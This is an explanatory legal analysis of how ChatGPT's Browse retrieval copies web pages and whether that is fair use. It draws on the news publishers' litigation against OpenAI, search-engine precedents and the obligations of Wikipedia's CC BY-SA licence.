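Bing is one of several suppliers to ChatGPT's search service. OpenAI's 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, says the service also draws on material provided directly by partners, including publishers such as the Associated Press, Reuters and the Financial Times. ChatGPT can also request structured data on weather, sport and finance from specialist providers, so it might answer a question about a football score without using a newspaper article.

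OpenAI says that over 96 percent of the copies the news plaintiffs attribute to Browse were only Bing search results, each with a short snippet. It says that in those cases it used the snippet to judge whether the result was relevant and sent no request to the publisher's website.

This figure helps OpenAI show that it usually took little text, but it is a share of alleged copies, not of answers. Suppose Bing returns 25 of the plaintiffs' articles for one question and ChatGPT opens one of them. ChatGPT receives only snippets of the other 24, or 96 percent, but its answer may depend heavily on the article it opened. The total number of copies also matters. If the plaintiffs had identified a million, the 4 percent that went beyond a snippet would amount to 40,000. Snippets also contain text from the articles, even if only a sentence or two.

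### Opening pages and selecting excerpts

ChatGPT then requests the pages it has chosen. Each website sends its pages to OpenAI's computers, much as it would to a reader's browser. One page may be enough to find the museum's hours, but OpenAI says a user can have ChatGPT read fifty sources on hurricanes or headphones. A single question can therefore lead to dozens of copied pages.

When a page arrives, Browse selects a limited excerpt of what OpenAI calls "relevant information" and places it in the model's prompt alongside the user's question. The excerpt from MoMA's page might include the opening hours but not the café menu. OpenAI therefore receives more of the page than it passes to the model. It says users don't see the excerpts.

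The model then writes its answer. If the excerpt gives the museum's opening time as 10:30, having that text in the prompt makes the model much more likely to write "10:30". The model's parameters don't change during this process, so the next user's question goes to the same model.

This process also makes verbatim copying easier, because the model can copy a passage from its prompt without having memorised it. Low rates of regurgitation from training are therefore little evidence of how closely an answer written using Browse might follow an article.

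The clearest figure on how long OpenAI keeps any of this is for ChatGPT's conversation logs. The company stores them in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for longer storage, according to News Plaintiffs (2026), who asked the court in July to sanction OpenAI. The publishers rely on the logs as their main evidence about retrieval, so the logs presumably record at least some of what Browse fetched. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, so some should have lasted well beyond the usual period. It is less clear how long OpenAI keeps a fetched page separately from the conversation.

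### The answer and its links

Finally, the user sees a reply with links to sources. If the question was when MoMA opens, the reply could be one sentence giving the opening time and a link to the museum's website. When ChatGPT has opened several pages, the model combines information from them. OpenAI says the model limits the number of words from any one source in the reply. This limit restricts word-for-word copying, but a close paraphrase could stay within it.

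MoMA's opening time is a convenient example for OpenAI because it is a single fact that the museum wants people to know. The motion also reproduces a real conversation from 26 September 2024, in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene was expected to make landfall. That answer is also a fact, but reporters and forecasters had to keep updating it, and it was useful for only a few hours. A summary of a restaurant review or a long investigation would draw on much more of the writer's work, which could affect whether the copying is lawful.

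The links are possible because the software can record which page supports which part of the reply. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers who build products with its models, describes the format. Replies include citations by default. Each citation has a data entry with the page's address and title, and the positions of the first and last characters of the part of the reply where the model used that source.

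The links can be easy to miss. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that the "Sources" button had sometimes moved from below ChatGPT's answers into a three-dot menu. Glenn Gabe, who noticed the change, thought it could reduce clicks on the cited pages.

ChatGPT also opens pages that it doesn't cite. Search Engine Land describes a small test by the researcher Mohanadasan, who used queries a shopper might enter. ChatGPT often fetched both Reddit and YouTube results, but it cited Reddit and not YouTube. Mohanadasan's explanation was that Reddit threads contain usable text, while YouTube results often contain only details about the video, without a full transcript. If he is right, many of the uncited pages contributed little to the answers. But a page could also inform an answer without being cited, and a small sample of shopping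 queries can't show how often this happens with news articles.

### The publishers' account

The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI used retrieval to answer users and that it "obtained News Plaintiffs' online content in real time" this way. Both sides therefore agree that ChatGPT collects text when someone asks a question, but they disagree about how often it takes the publishers' articles and how much of each article reaches the user.

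OpenAI emphasises the excerpts that users never see. In the *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in June, publishers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of copying and displaying the contents of websites. Anticipating the defence that the user, not the companies, infringes by asking the question, they argue that the companies still contributed materially by supplying the unauthorised copy.

PPC Land reports that the publishers' summary judgment brief lists tools that third parties built on OpenAI's platform, including "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". Another, "Article Reader", offers to summarise a paywalled article when the user supplies its address. The names show that some people wanted ChatGPT to replace a visit to the article, though names alone don't prove that the tools work.

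The publishers also object to the evidence on how often Browse used their work, arguing that the sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations contains too few that involved retrieval. They say OpenAI had deleted more than a million of the conversations originally selected and replaced them with others, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Their expert's estimate of the effect is redacted in the public version of their motion. Two other collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, contain no retrieval data, so the publishers have little else to examine.

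They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic grounding" on their articles, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced the logs properly.

If the publishers are right about the sample, ChatGPT made more retrieval copies than the surviving logs indicate. But the missing conversations would change the 96 percent figure only if ChatGPT had opened pages unusually often or unusually rarely in them.

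### OpenAI's crawlers

When an automated program requests a page, it can identify itself with a name called a user agent. Websites use these names in robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages they may visit, so a newspaper can allow one program and refuse another.

In its current documentation, OpenAI describes separate programs for training, search and users' requests:

| Program | When it visits | Purpose | If robots.txt refuses it |
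|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Automatically | Collects pages that OpenAI may use for training | OpenAI treats this as a request not to train on the site's content |
| OAI-SearchBot | Automatically | Finds websites to show in ChatGPT's search results | The site doesn't appear in search answers, but may appear as a navigational link |
| ChatGPT-User | When a user's request prompts a visit | Opens a page for that user | The refusal "may not apply" |

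A fourth program, OAI-AdsBot, checks pages that advertisers submit to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it doesn't train its main models on what this program collects.

The settings for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot are independent, so a newspaper can stay out of training and still appear in search answers. Changes to the search setting take effect after about a day. If a site allows both programs, however, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the same saved copy of an article for both training and search, which complicates the Foundation's distinction between the two.

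ChatGPT-User is the program most likely to open MoMA's page in the example. When OpenAI announced it in March 2023, the company said it would obey robots.txt. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI removed this commitment from its documentation on 9 December 2025. OpenAI says the current rule exists because a user, not an automatic crawl, starts the visit. A website can still set its server to reject the program by using the IP addresses that OpenAI publishes, as the Times did in April 2024.

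Blocking OpenAI's programs may not keep an article's text out of ChatGPT's search results, because ChatGPT also uses snippets from Bing, which makes them from pages collected by its own crawler, bingbot. Most of the alleged Browse copies were Bing snippets. A publisher that also blocked bingbot would risk losing readers who use Bing.

Search Engine World reports that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI said it would support a shared robots.txt signal. With one entry, a website could ask all participating AI companies not to train on its pages. The signal doesn't cover retrieval, so a site that wants to refuse both would need further settings.

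### Training and retrieval compared

A model could answer the question about MoMA without Browse, because many web pages mention the museum's usual hours and training may have made the right time a probable answer. But the model could not check for a holiday closure on 23 July, and OpenAI could not identify the page that supplied the answer. With Browse, the software has the page's address before the model starts writing, so ChatGPT can credit the page, as Wikipedia's licence requires.

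| | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Time of copying | Before the model's release, often months or years before the question | Snippets and pages reach ChatGPT after the user asks, though a search engine may have copied the pages earlier |
| Link to a particular source | Very weak: each page makes small changes to parameters that billions of pages share | Direct: the prompt contains passages from pages with known addresses |
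| Freshness | Stops at the knowledge cutoff | As recent as the search index or the live page |
| Crediting the source | Rarely possible, unless the model reproduces a recognisable passage | Possible for each page used, although ChatGPT may not cite them all |

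## Whether fetching pages for answers is fair use

*Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the two California decisions that help OpenAI on training, did not involve a chatbot that looks up information. Judge Stein could agree with both and still find that retrieval is not fair use. The Justice Department's statement supporting OpenAI is consistent with that result. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government wants courts to assess fair use "use by use" and to consider training separately from what a model shows the public. The government defends training unless a distinct use substitutes for protected expression, so its support doesn't automatically extend to Browse.

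Retrieval produces internal copies of snippets and pages, and ChatGPT may also repeat some of a writer's wording in its answer. An answer that contains only facts does not infringe copyright, but OpenAI must still justify the internal copies because they reproduce the writer's wording.

### The Foundation's objection

According to Rijo, the Foundation objects that retrieval disturbs the flow of information between authors and audiences. In its announcement, quoted by The A.V. Club, the Foundation warns that "blanket fair use" could produce "a more closed web" with fewer secondary sources. Wikipedia depends on those sources because its rules require volunteers to base articles on published work, such as newspaper reports.

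None of the four fair use factors quite covers this concern. The fourth is the effect of the use on the market for a work or its value, but Wikipedia's articles are free, so it loses no sale when someone reads a summary of one in ChatGPT. It may lose a visitor who would have corrected a mistake or donated, but the leading cases on market harm deal with lost sales and licence fees. The factor fits a newspaper better, since a visit can bring in advertising money or a subscription.

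The Foundation's view that scraping a web page is not a copyright "use" causes it another difficulty. The same should then be true when ChatGPT opens a page to answer a question, so the Foundation would have to base its objection on what happens afterwards, in the prompt and the answer.

The Foundation overstated its case when it told Judge Stein that neither party deeply explores how fetching pages disturbs the relationship between writers and readers. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) discusses Browse on pages 12 to 21 and covers all four fair use factors, though it treats that relationship narrowly. OpenAI argues that publishers do not own the facts that readers get from ChatGPT without opening the article.

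The news plaintiffs also consider readers, mainly as customers. PPC Land reports that they cite Microsoft records showing that people click through to the plaintiffs' sites less often from Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, than from ordinary Bing searches. The public version of the brief omits the figures.

### Search tools for books, television and news

Courts in New York have ruled on several earlier services that copied other people's work to help users find things.

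OpenAI relies most on *Google Books*, in which the Second Circuit approved a tool that showed searchers very little of each scanned book. A snippet was about an eighth of a page, a search returned at most three from any book, and Google permanently withheld one page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted. The court concluded that the snippets helped people judge whether a book was relevant and were too fragmentary to replace it.

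The judges accepted that Google would cost authors some sales. They imagined a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio. A snippet from a biography supplies the year, 1921, and the student no longer needs the book. The judges did not count that loss, because the biographer's copyright doesn't cover the date.

In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the same court ruled against a search service. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels, made them searchable by their captions, and let business customers watch clips of up to ten minutes for $500 a month. Fox challenged only the clips, not the search function. The court found the clips modestly transformative, since they let customers find the footage they needed among a vast amount of broadcasting, but it rejected the fair use defence. News segments are short, so a ten-minute clip probably gave a customer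 everything Fox had broadcast on the subject. TVEyes was also selling something Fox could have charged for.

In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), Meltwater crawled news websites and sent its subscribers the headline, the opening words and a passage around their search term from each matching article. The excerpts contained between 4.5 and 61 percent of each AP article in the case. Judge Denise Cote, of the same trial court as Judge Stein, held that the copying was not fair use. Meltwater had compared itself to a search engine, but she thought it was closer to a clipping service, partly because subscribers clicked through to the articles only about 0.08 percent of the time.

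The publishers can cite *TVEyes* and *Meltwater* to argue that a useful search tool may still take too much from a news organisation. OpenAI can reply that TVEyes showed its customers Fox's footage and Meltwater gave its subscribers the AP's sentences, whereas ChatGPT normally writes its own. *Google Books* is also an imperfect precedent for OpenAI, because Google's snippets directed people to a book, while ChatGPT tries to give them the answer.

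*Google Books* binds Judge Stein, and so does *TVEyes*, which applied *Google Books* to news. It is therefore surprising that OpenAI does not cite *TVEyes*. *Meltwater*, which is two years older than *Google Books*, does not bind him, and OpenAI mentions it only in a footnote about implied licences.

*Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a less famous decision, may be a closer comparison for ChatGPT's summaries. Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. The Second Circuit held that most of the abstracts infringed because they followed the articles so closely that they were largely translations, and it rejected Comline's fair use defence. OpenAI correctly cites the case for the rule that someone may restate facts in a different arrangement and different phrasing, but Comline lost because most of its abstracts didn't do this.

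### The purpose of fetching a page

OpenAI describes Browse as "an interactive research tool". It says newspapers report events and try to hold a reader's attention, while Browse finds pages at a user's request, extracts facts and writes an original reply with citations. OpenAI argues that copying a work internally to get at its unprotected content is a recognised fair purpose. It cites *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), in which the Second Circuit listed reasons that can justify copying. The court ruled against Amilus, which had put a photographer's picture on its subscription website without any such reason.

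Two cases from other circuits support OpenAI more directly. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that this copying was fair use even though the new games competed with Sega's. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), a software firm tried to use its copyright in a database program to keep a rival business from getting local tax assessors' records. The Seventh Circuit said the business could copy the program's protected structure if it had no other way to extract the data.

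ChatGPT likewise has to copy an article to find out what it contains. But people read news largely for the facts that reporters have gathered, whereas they did not buy Sega's games to study the code, and the copyright owner in *WIREdata* had not gathered the tax records. When Browse extracts the facts from an article for a reader, it does something close to what the publisher already does.

The publishers base their case on that resemblance. Under *Warhol*, a copier whose purpose matches the original's needs a stronger justification. The Times argues that OpenAI and Microsoft used its work to build commercial substitutes, according to Axios. Whitford (2026), in *US copyright owners seek fresh take on transformative fair use*, observes that the copyright owners don't deny ChatGPT's many novel uses but say an innovative product can still be a substitute. PPC Land reports that the news plaintiffs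 quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who described the advantage of chatbots as answering a question rather than returning links to look through. The search tool in *Google Books*, by contrast, was meant to lead people to books.

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, addressed retrieval in the May 2025 pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when the aim is to summarise or abridge the retrieved works, such as news articles, than when it is to provide links. This view favours the publishers, but it is only advice, and Judge Stein may disagree with it. The distinction is also hard to apply to ChatGPT, because its replies usually contain both a summary and links.

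The purpose of retrieval seems to vary with the question. A user who asks ChatGPT to compare fifty sources on headphones gets a comparison that no single review contains. A user who gives it the address of one article and asks for a summary gets a shorter version of that article, and may want it for the same reason people read the original. OpenAI wants a ruling that covers both uses. The first factor looks much more favorable to OpenAI in the headphones example, so a judge who agreed with it there would still have reason to consider single-article summaries separately.

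### How much of an article Browse uses

Under the second factor, OpenAI emphasises that the articles are published and mostly factual. The motion opens with the appointment of Gustavo Dudamel as music director of the New York Philharmonic, the Dow's 52-week high of 54,744 on 5 August 2026, and the new iPhone's battery life of 24 hours and 31 minutes. Nobody owns these facts, including the battery life, which someone had to run a phone down to measure. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a dispute over copied telephone listings, that such effort doesn't create a copyright.

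The second factor is still unlikely to decide much. The judges in *TVEyes* said that others may not freely copy and redistribute news reports just because the reports are factual.

The third factor, how much of the work was used, depends on which copy the court measures. *Google Books* favours measuring what the public can see, which for Browse means the answer and not the excerpts in the prompt. OpenAI also cites *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*, a 2014 decision about a digital library of scanned books, where the Second Circuit asked whether the copying was reasonably necessary for its purpose. That standard favours Browse, which can hardly pick out the relevant part of a page before it has received the page.

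*TVEyes* makes it risky for OpenAI to rely only on how small a share of the text it uses. A ten-minute clip was a tiny share of Fox's output, but it gave the customer the part that mattered. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), after The Nation magazine printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. They were a very small part of the book, but they came from its most valuable passages, and the Court found the use unfair.

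Suppose a 1,200-word investigation finds that a bridge failed three safety inspections. ChatGPT could report this in 20 words, and many readers would need nothing more. If those words state only the finding, ChatGPT copies none of the reporter's expression, and the third fair use factor favours OpenAI even though the answer reveals the most interesting part of the article. If ChatGPT instead reproduces the passage in which the reporter describes the inspector's warning, *Harper & Row* and *TVEyes* become much more relevant.

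### Market harm from answers

OpenAI's argument on the fourth factor follows from the Roosevelt example. A publisher may lose a reader who learned a fact from ChatGPT, but OpenAI says *Google Books* "forecloses" any claim over that loss. In its view, this would be true even if Browse and every other chatbot paraphrased or summarised the facts in an article, because the publisher's loss would still come from something copyright doesn't protect.

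This reasoning is consistent, and *Google Books* strongly supports it for a single fact. The decision less clearly covers a service designed to answer questions. The Second Circuit wrote that a snippet would "at times" satisfy a searcher by conveying a historical fact, but it was describing an occasional side effect of a tool for finding books. Browse's purpose is to satisfy the searcher. A judge could decide that this difference changes only the number of lost readers, not the legal principle, but the Second Circuit had no reason to settle the point in 2015.

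The publishers have a better argument about licence fees. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) points to earlier deals that let Google, Meta and Apple use the paper's journalism in their news products. The Times says it spent months seeking a similar deal with OpenAI and Microsoft. Other publishers did reach one with OpenAI, and some supply material directly to ChatGPT's search service. These deals are better evidence of a market for retrieval than for training, because the companies are paying for material that will inform ChatGPT's answers.

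In *TVEyes*, the court counted the licensing revenue that Fox lost. OpenAI could reply, as it does on training, that the argument from lost fees is circular. Sag adds in his brief that licences that buy access or avoid litigation do not establish a broader market. A publisher might be selling OpenAI early access, a convenient data feed or paywalled pages, and such a sale does not prove that OpenAI needed permission to copy a free page. *TVEyes* also concerned clips of Fox's own broadcasts, so it helps the publishers less if ChatGPT's answers contain only facts. They would then have to tie the lost fees to the internal copies.

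Sag also argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible, though he is discussing training, which uses trillions of words at once. Licensing is more manageable for retrieval in one respect, because the software could record a payment for each page it opens to answer a question. But users can ask about anything, so OpenAI would need to agree terms with a vast number of websites before it knew which ones it would use.

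Microsoft defends "web grounding" in Copilot by arguing that the news publishers have "every ability to opt out" and "no evidence of market substitution", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). The opt-out is better evidence of consent than of fair use, because copyright does not normally require an owner to object in advance. The evidence on whether publishers lost visits is disputed.

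### Where a restated fact becomes copied expression

OpenAI's case for retrieval depends on ChatGPT taking the facts from an article but not the writing. Suppose a reporter writes, "By dawn the river had eaten the bakery, the bank and the only road out." A chatbot may freely report that a flood destroyed two businesses and cut off the town overnight. But if it writes that by sunrise the river had swallowed the bakery, the bank and the sole road out of town, it has changed several words but kept the reporter's image and the order of her details. One such sentence might be too little to matter, but a whole article paraphrased this way would look like a copy.

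The Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR) accused OpenAI of infringing its articles with "abridgments", which were detailed summaries, usually in bullet points. In April 2025, Judge Stein of the Southern District of New York found that the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, so they were not substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. He dismissed the claim "with prejudice", which means that CIR cannot bring it again.

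The ruling helps OpenAI because many of ChatGPT's answers about news resemble those summaries. But the judge ruled only on the examples CIR had submitted, so a summary that followed an article's phrasing could lead to a different result. He also did not decide whether OpenAI could lawfully copy an article internally to summarise it, so the publishers could still have a claim over the fetched pages even if they lost on every bullet-point answer.

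In the same opinion, Judge Stein dismissed the publishers' claims of "hot news" misappropriation. That doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's 1918 decision in *International News Service v. Associated Press*. OpenAI cites the case to show that the facts in a news report are free to use. But the Associated Press won, because the Court considered it unfair competition for a rival agency to sell the AP's fresh news as its own. With those claims dismissed, a newspaper that is first to report where a hurricane will land has to rely on copyright, which protects its account of the storm but not the forecast.

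Judge Stein's second ruling on summaries, in October 2025, went against OpenAI. The book authors had submitted ChatGPT outputs that included a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* explains that Stein let the claim proceed because a reasonable jury could find such outputs substantially similar to the books. He wrote that the summary conveyed the novel's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". He expressed no view on whether the outputs were fair use.

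The rulings are consistent because a reporter describes events that happened, such as a flood, while a novelist invents them, as George R.R. Martin invented the deaths in *A Game of Thrones*. The Second Circuit applied the same principle in *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), which concerned a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The publisher said its questions only tested facts about the programme, but the court held that those "facts" were the writers' creative expression.

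Much of what newspapers and magazines publish falls between the bridge inspection and the novel. A restaurant critic may report that the soup was cold, which is a fact, and compare the dining room to an airport lounge, which is her own expression. A long feature may withhold a detail until the end for effect. A chatbot can repeat the underlying information, but the more closely it follows the writer's comparisons and structure, the less Judge Stein's first ruling helps OpenAI.

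### The risk to Wikipedia's own summaries

The October ruling could also affect Wikipedia, which has plot summaries of thousands of novels and films. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, Sag warned that the opinion makes even short summaries of popular fiction "very likely infringing" unless they qualify as fair use. He compared them with the Kinderguides, which condensed classic novels for young children. In *Penguin Random House v. Colting*, a court in the same district held that the guides infringed the novels despite their educational purpose. Sag had asked his students every year why a Wikipedia plot summary would probably be treated differently, but he wrote that the ruling might make him reconsider.

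His reading goes further than the ruling. Judge Stein decided only that a jury could find infringement, and the summary he described was detailed. Wikipedia would also have a better fair use argument than the Kinderguides did. Its plot summaries usually sit beside information about a book's writing and reception, and few parents would read one to a child in place of the story. But Wikipedia would still depend on a judge's view of fair use, which is less secure than not infringing in the first place.

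The Foundation has a wider interest in keeping summaries lawful. Wikipedia's volunteers read newspapers and books, restate the facts in their own words and cite the source, which is close to how OpenAI describes Browse. If paraphrasing an article with a link were unlawful, most of Wikipedia would be at legal risk. However, volunteers normally read an article in the way its publisher expects, while OpenAI copies it by machine to supply a commercial service. The Foundation's case against retrieval is therefore safer for Wikipedia if it is limited to answers that reproduce a page's wording than if it covers any answer based on a page.

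### The suits against Cohere and Perplexity

Other judges in Manhattan have considered retrieval in suits by publishers, but their 2025 rulings did not decide whether it is fair use.

In February 2025 a group of publishers including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and the Guardian sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. They accused it of copying articles for training and retrieval, and of delivering verbatim copies and "substitutive summaries". Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the claim over the summaries, arguing that they conveyed only facts. She refused in November 2025, finding that the publishers had plausibly alleged that some summaries went well beyond the facts and copied the articles' organisation and style.

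That outcome is compatible with Judge Stein's ruling on the CIR articles, because he considered bullet points that differed from the originals in structure and tone, while Judge McMahon considered examples that allegedly followed them. The *Cohere* ruling means that OpenAI cannot defend an output just by calling it a summary. A court may have to compare individual answers with individual articles, which is difficult to do for millions of articles on summary judgment.

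A lawsuit against Perplexity, whose "answer engine" searches the web and writes replies with citations, tests retrieval more directly. The New York Post and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, sued the company in October 2024. They objected to Perplexity copying articles for retrieval and to answers that they said replaced visits to their sites. Perplexity had advertised that its users could "skip the links". In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the suit or move it to California, but she ruled only on where the case belonged, not on fair use.

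The Times and the Chicago Tribune, which are also suing OpenAI, each sued Perplexity in December 2025. Perplexity's main product is built around retrieval, so a fair use ruling in either case could address retrieval with much less argument about training.

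## What obeying a page's licence would require of a chatbot

If Judge Stein decides that retrieval is not fair use, OpenAI will need permission for the copies that Browse makes. Wikipedia's volunteers have already given everyone permission, on the conditions of the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence (CC BY-SA), but The New York Times has not. Following each page's licence, as the Foundation proposes, would therefore require little of OpenAI for a Wikipedia article but possibly a lot for a newspaper article.

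### What CC BY-SA permits and requires

The non-profit Creative Commons wrote the licence for anyone to use. It lets people copy a text, publish all or part of it, and adapt it, even for profit, without paying.

The conditions apply when someone "shares" the text, which means providing it to the public in a way that requires copyright permission. That person must:

- keep the authors' names, the copyright notice, and the notices about the licence and warranties, if the licensor supplied them, with a link to the original where practicable;
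- indicate any changes to the text;
- state that the text is under CC BY-SA, and include the licence or a link to it.

Anyone reusing a page may give credit in "any reasonable manner" that suits the medium, and a link to a page containing the required information may be enough. Under Wikipedia's terms of use, volunteers agree that a link to the article is sufficient credit. Each article has a history page listing the accounts that edited it.

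Share-alike is an additional condition that applies only to adaptations. Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation* uses translation as an example. Someone who publishes a Welsh translation of an English Wikipedia article must release it under CC BY-SA or a compatible licence, and may not add terms that restrict its reuse. Szkalej and Senftleben, researchers at the University of Amsterdam, write that open projects rely on such clauses to stop others from misappropriating shared knowledge.

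Placing an unaltered work beside other material does not usually create an adaptation. In *Drauglis v. Kappa Map Group* (2015), a map company had printed a photograph, available under an earlier version of the licence, on the cover of an atlas. A federal court in Washington held that the company did not have to release the whole atlas on the same terms.

CC BY-SA allows ChatGPT to fetch a Wikipedia article and place an excerpt in the prompt without giving credit, because no member of the public sees those copies. The licence's conditions can apply only to the answer shown to the user.

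OpenAI might argue that even the answer isn't public, because it goes to one user in a private conversation. That argument seems weak for a service open to almost anyone. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025), the December ruling on Ziff Davis's claims, let the publisher pursue a claim that ChatGPT distributes copies of its articles. The ruling relied partly on the allegation that OpenAI's terms purport to transfer ownership of outputs to users. But it applied the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, so it leaves open what "share" means in the licence. The privacy argument would be stronger for a chatbot that a company runs only for its own staff, since Creative Commons treats a translation for use within one office as private.

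### Why a fair use ruling would remove the conditions

CC BY-SA gives people permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. Where fair use already allows the copying, they need no permission and, in the licence's words, "do not need to comply with its terms and conditions". A reviewer who quotes a Wikipedia paragraph under fair use to criticise it may ignore the licence, although naming the source is still good practice.

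Judge Stein therefore can't use the licence to decide whether retrieval is lawful. The licence matters only if the Foundation first wins the fair use argument. If OpenAI wins, the licence gives Wikipedia's authors no right to credit, even where ChatGPT repeats their wording. The Foundation's position on training likewise implies that if training is fair use, developers don't have to credit Wikipedia for it.

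A different Creative Commons licence wouldn't help because, as Creative Commons explains, none of its licences overrides copyright's exceptions. The organisation reconsidered its advice on choosing a licence and left it largely unchanged in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, posted in September 2026.

Creative Commons is trying to secure credit in other ways. *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) describes its plans for CC signals, a framework for stating how AI developers should treat shared work. Attribution was a preference in the first version, but Creative Commons now wants to make it a requirement, and says RAG already makes credit possible. If retrieval is fair use, however, a developer would not infringe copyright by ignoring such a signal.

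### Three answers from one Wikipedia article

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about the Tay Bridge, a Scottish railway bridge that collapsed in a storm, and Browse opens the Wikipedia article. The table applies if the answer is not fair use.

| What ChatGPT does | Credit | Is a bare link enough? | Share-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes two sentences | Required | Probably, if the user can easily see it | Probably doesn't apply |
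| Closely paraphrases a paragraph | Required, with a note of the changes | Probably not | Could apply to the paraphrase, and perhaps to more of the answer |
| States the date of the collapse | Not required | No link required | Doesn't apply |

A two-sentence quotation can contain enough original wording for copyright to protect it. A link would take the user to the article, which names the licence and leads to the list of authors. Martech Zone's *CC BY-SA* says people commonly accept a link as credit for the authors, but each copy also needs a licence notice. The licence text favours the view that a link is enough, but only if it is a reasonable way to give the information. A link beside the quotation is much easier to defend than one inside a three-dot menu.

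Share-alike probably doesn't apply, because ChatGPT has not changed the sentences it quotes. The main uncertainty is that a chatbot may include a quotation in its own explanation of the same subject, whereas Creative Commons' explanation concerns an unmodified work placed alongside "unrelated materials". A court might treat that use as an adaptation, though *Drauglis* suggests that the licence would not cover the rest of the answer.

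Share-alike applies to a chatbot's paraphrase only if it is close enough to the original to need copyright permission. Judge Stein's ruling on the Center for Investigative Reporting's articles suggests that a bullet-point summary with a new structure would not need permission. The chatbot could still need it for a paraphrase that follows the original paragraph sentence by sentence.

A bare link would then not be enough, because readers can't tell from the Wikipedia article that ChatGPT changed the wording. OpenAI could add a short line such as "Adapted from Wikipedia, CC BY-SA 4.0", linked to the article and the licence. Browse already has the article's address, so this would be a small engineering task.

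Releasing the paraphrase under CC BY-SA is more difficult. ERCIM News, a European computing magazine, points out that text an AI system writes without enough human input has no copyright, so nobody can put it under a Creative Commons licence. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright law also requires a human author. OpenAI may therefore have no rights of its own to license in the paraphrase. Wording kept from the original would still belong to Wikipedia's authors and remain under their licence.

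Even then, share-alike could have a practical effect, because CC BY-SA prohibits extra restrictions on reuse. OpenAI's terms of use have long barred customers from using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. OpenAI would probably have to waive that rule for a paraphrase that counted as an adaptation.

It is also unsettled how much of the answer share-alike would cover. In a primer, Creative Commons advises developers to use the original licence for publicly shared outputs "based on ShareAlike content", but warns that this cautious advice is "likely to lead to overcompliance". The licence's definition of an adaptation supports a narrower reading, in which share-alike would not cover an independent paragraph about another bridge.

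ChatGPT can say that the bridge fell on 28 December 1879 without crediting anyone, because copyright doesn't protect facts. This limits how far the licence can address the Foundation's wider complaint. A user who wanted only the date has no reason to visit Wikipedia, and the licence doesn't require ChatGPT to link to it.

### A news article with all rights reserved

If Browse found the date in a Times article instead, the answer would still be free to use. But if retrieval is not fair use, OpenAI would need the newspaper's permission for the internal copy it made to find the date. Crediting the Times wouldn't be enough, because the Times reserves all its rights and has not given general permission to copy its articles in exchange for credit.

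Making an article free to read doesn't give other companies a right to copy it. Ziff Davis, for example, says in its complaint that it rarely uses paywalls and earns much of its revenue from advertising, content licensing and commissions on products that readers buy through its links.

To obey an all-rights-reserved notice, OpenAI would have to get the publisher's permission, usually by paying, or not use the page. Some sellers already license training and retrieval separately. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences on behalf of publishers, has a training licence that allows the trained system to give short answers and summaries, but customers need a separate licence for RAG. This separation is weak evidence of what the law requires, because sellers have an obvious reason to prefer two fees to one.

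Wikipedia's contributors waive royalties as far as the law allows. The Foundation's Wikimedia Enterprise service charges for convenient delivery of the text, which anyone may copy for free.

### OpenAI's implied licence argument

OpenAI's fallback argument, if it loses on fair use, is that the news plaintiffs impliedly licensed the copies until they blocked its browsing program. OpenAI announced the program in March 2023 and explained how to block it. It says the publishers knew this, managed their own robots.txt files and ran web scrapers themselves. It relies on *De Forest Radio v. United States* (1927), in which the Supreme Court held that a patent owner's conduct could amount to a licence.

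OpenAI gives these dates for when the plaintiffs blocked the program:

- The Times waited nearly a year, and added a server-level block in April 2024.
- The Intercept did so in January 2024.
- The public version of the motion omits the dates for Ziff Davis, the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting.

OpenAI's closest precedents are about search engines. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued in Nevada because Google showed stored copies of stories from his website. He knew that a simple tag would prevent this and chose not to use it, so the court found that he had licensed the copies. A Pennsylvania court followed the same reasoning in *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), which also involved stored copies of a writer's free web pages. But it let the writer pursue a claim over copies shown after he sued, because the lawsuit itself might have withdrawn his permission.

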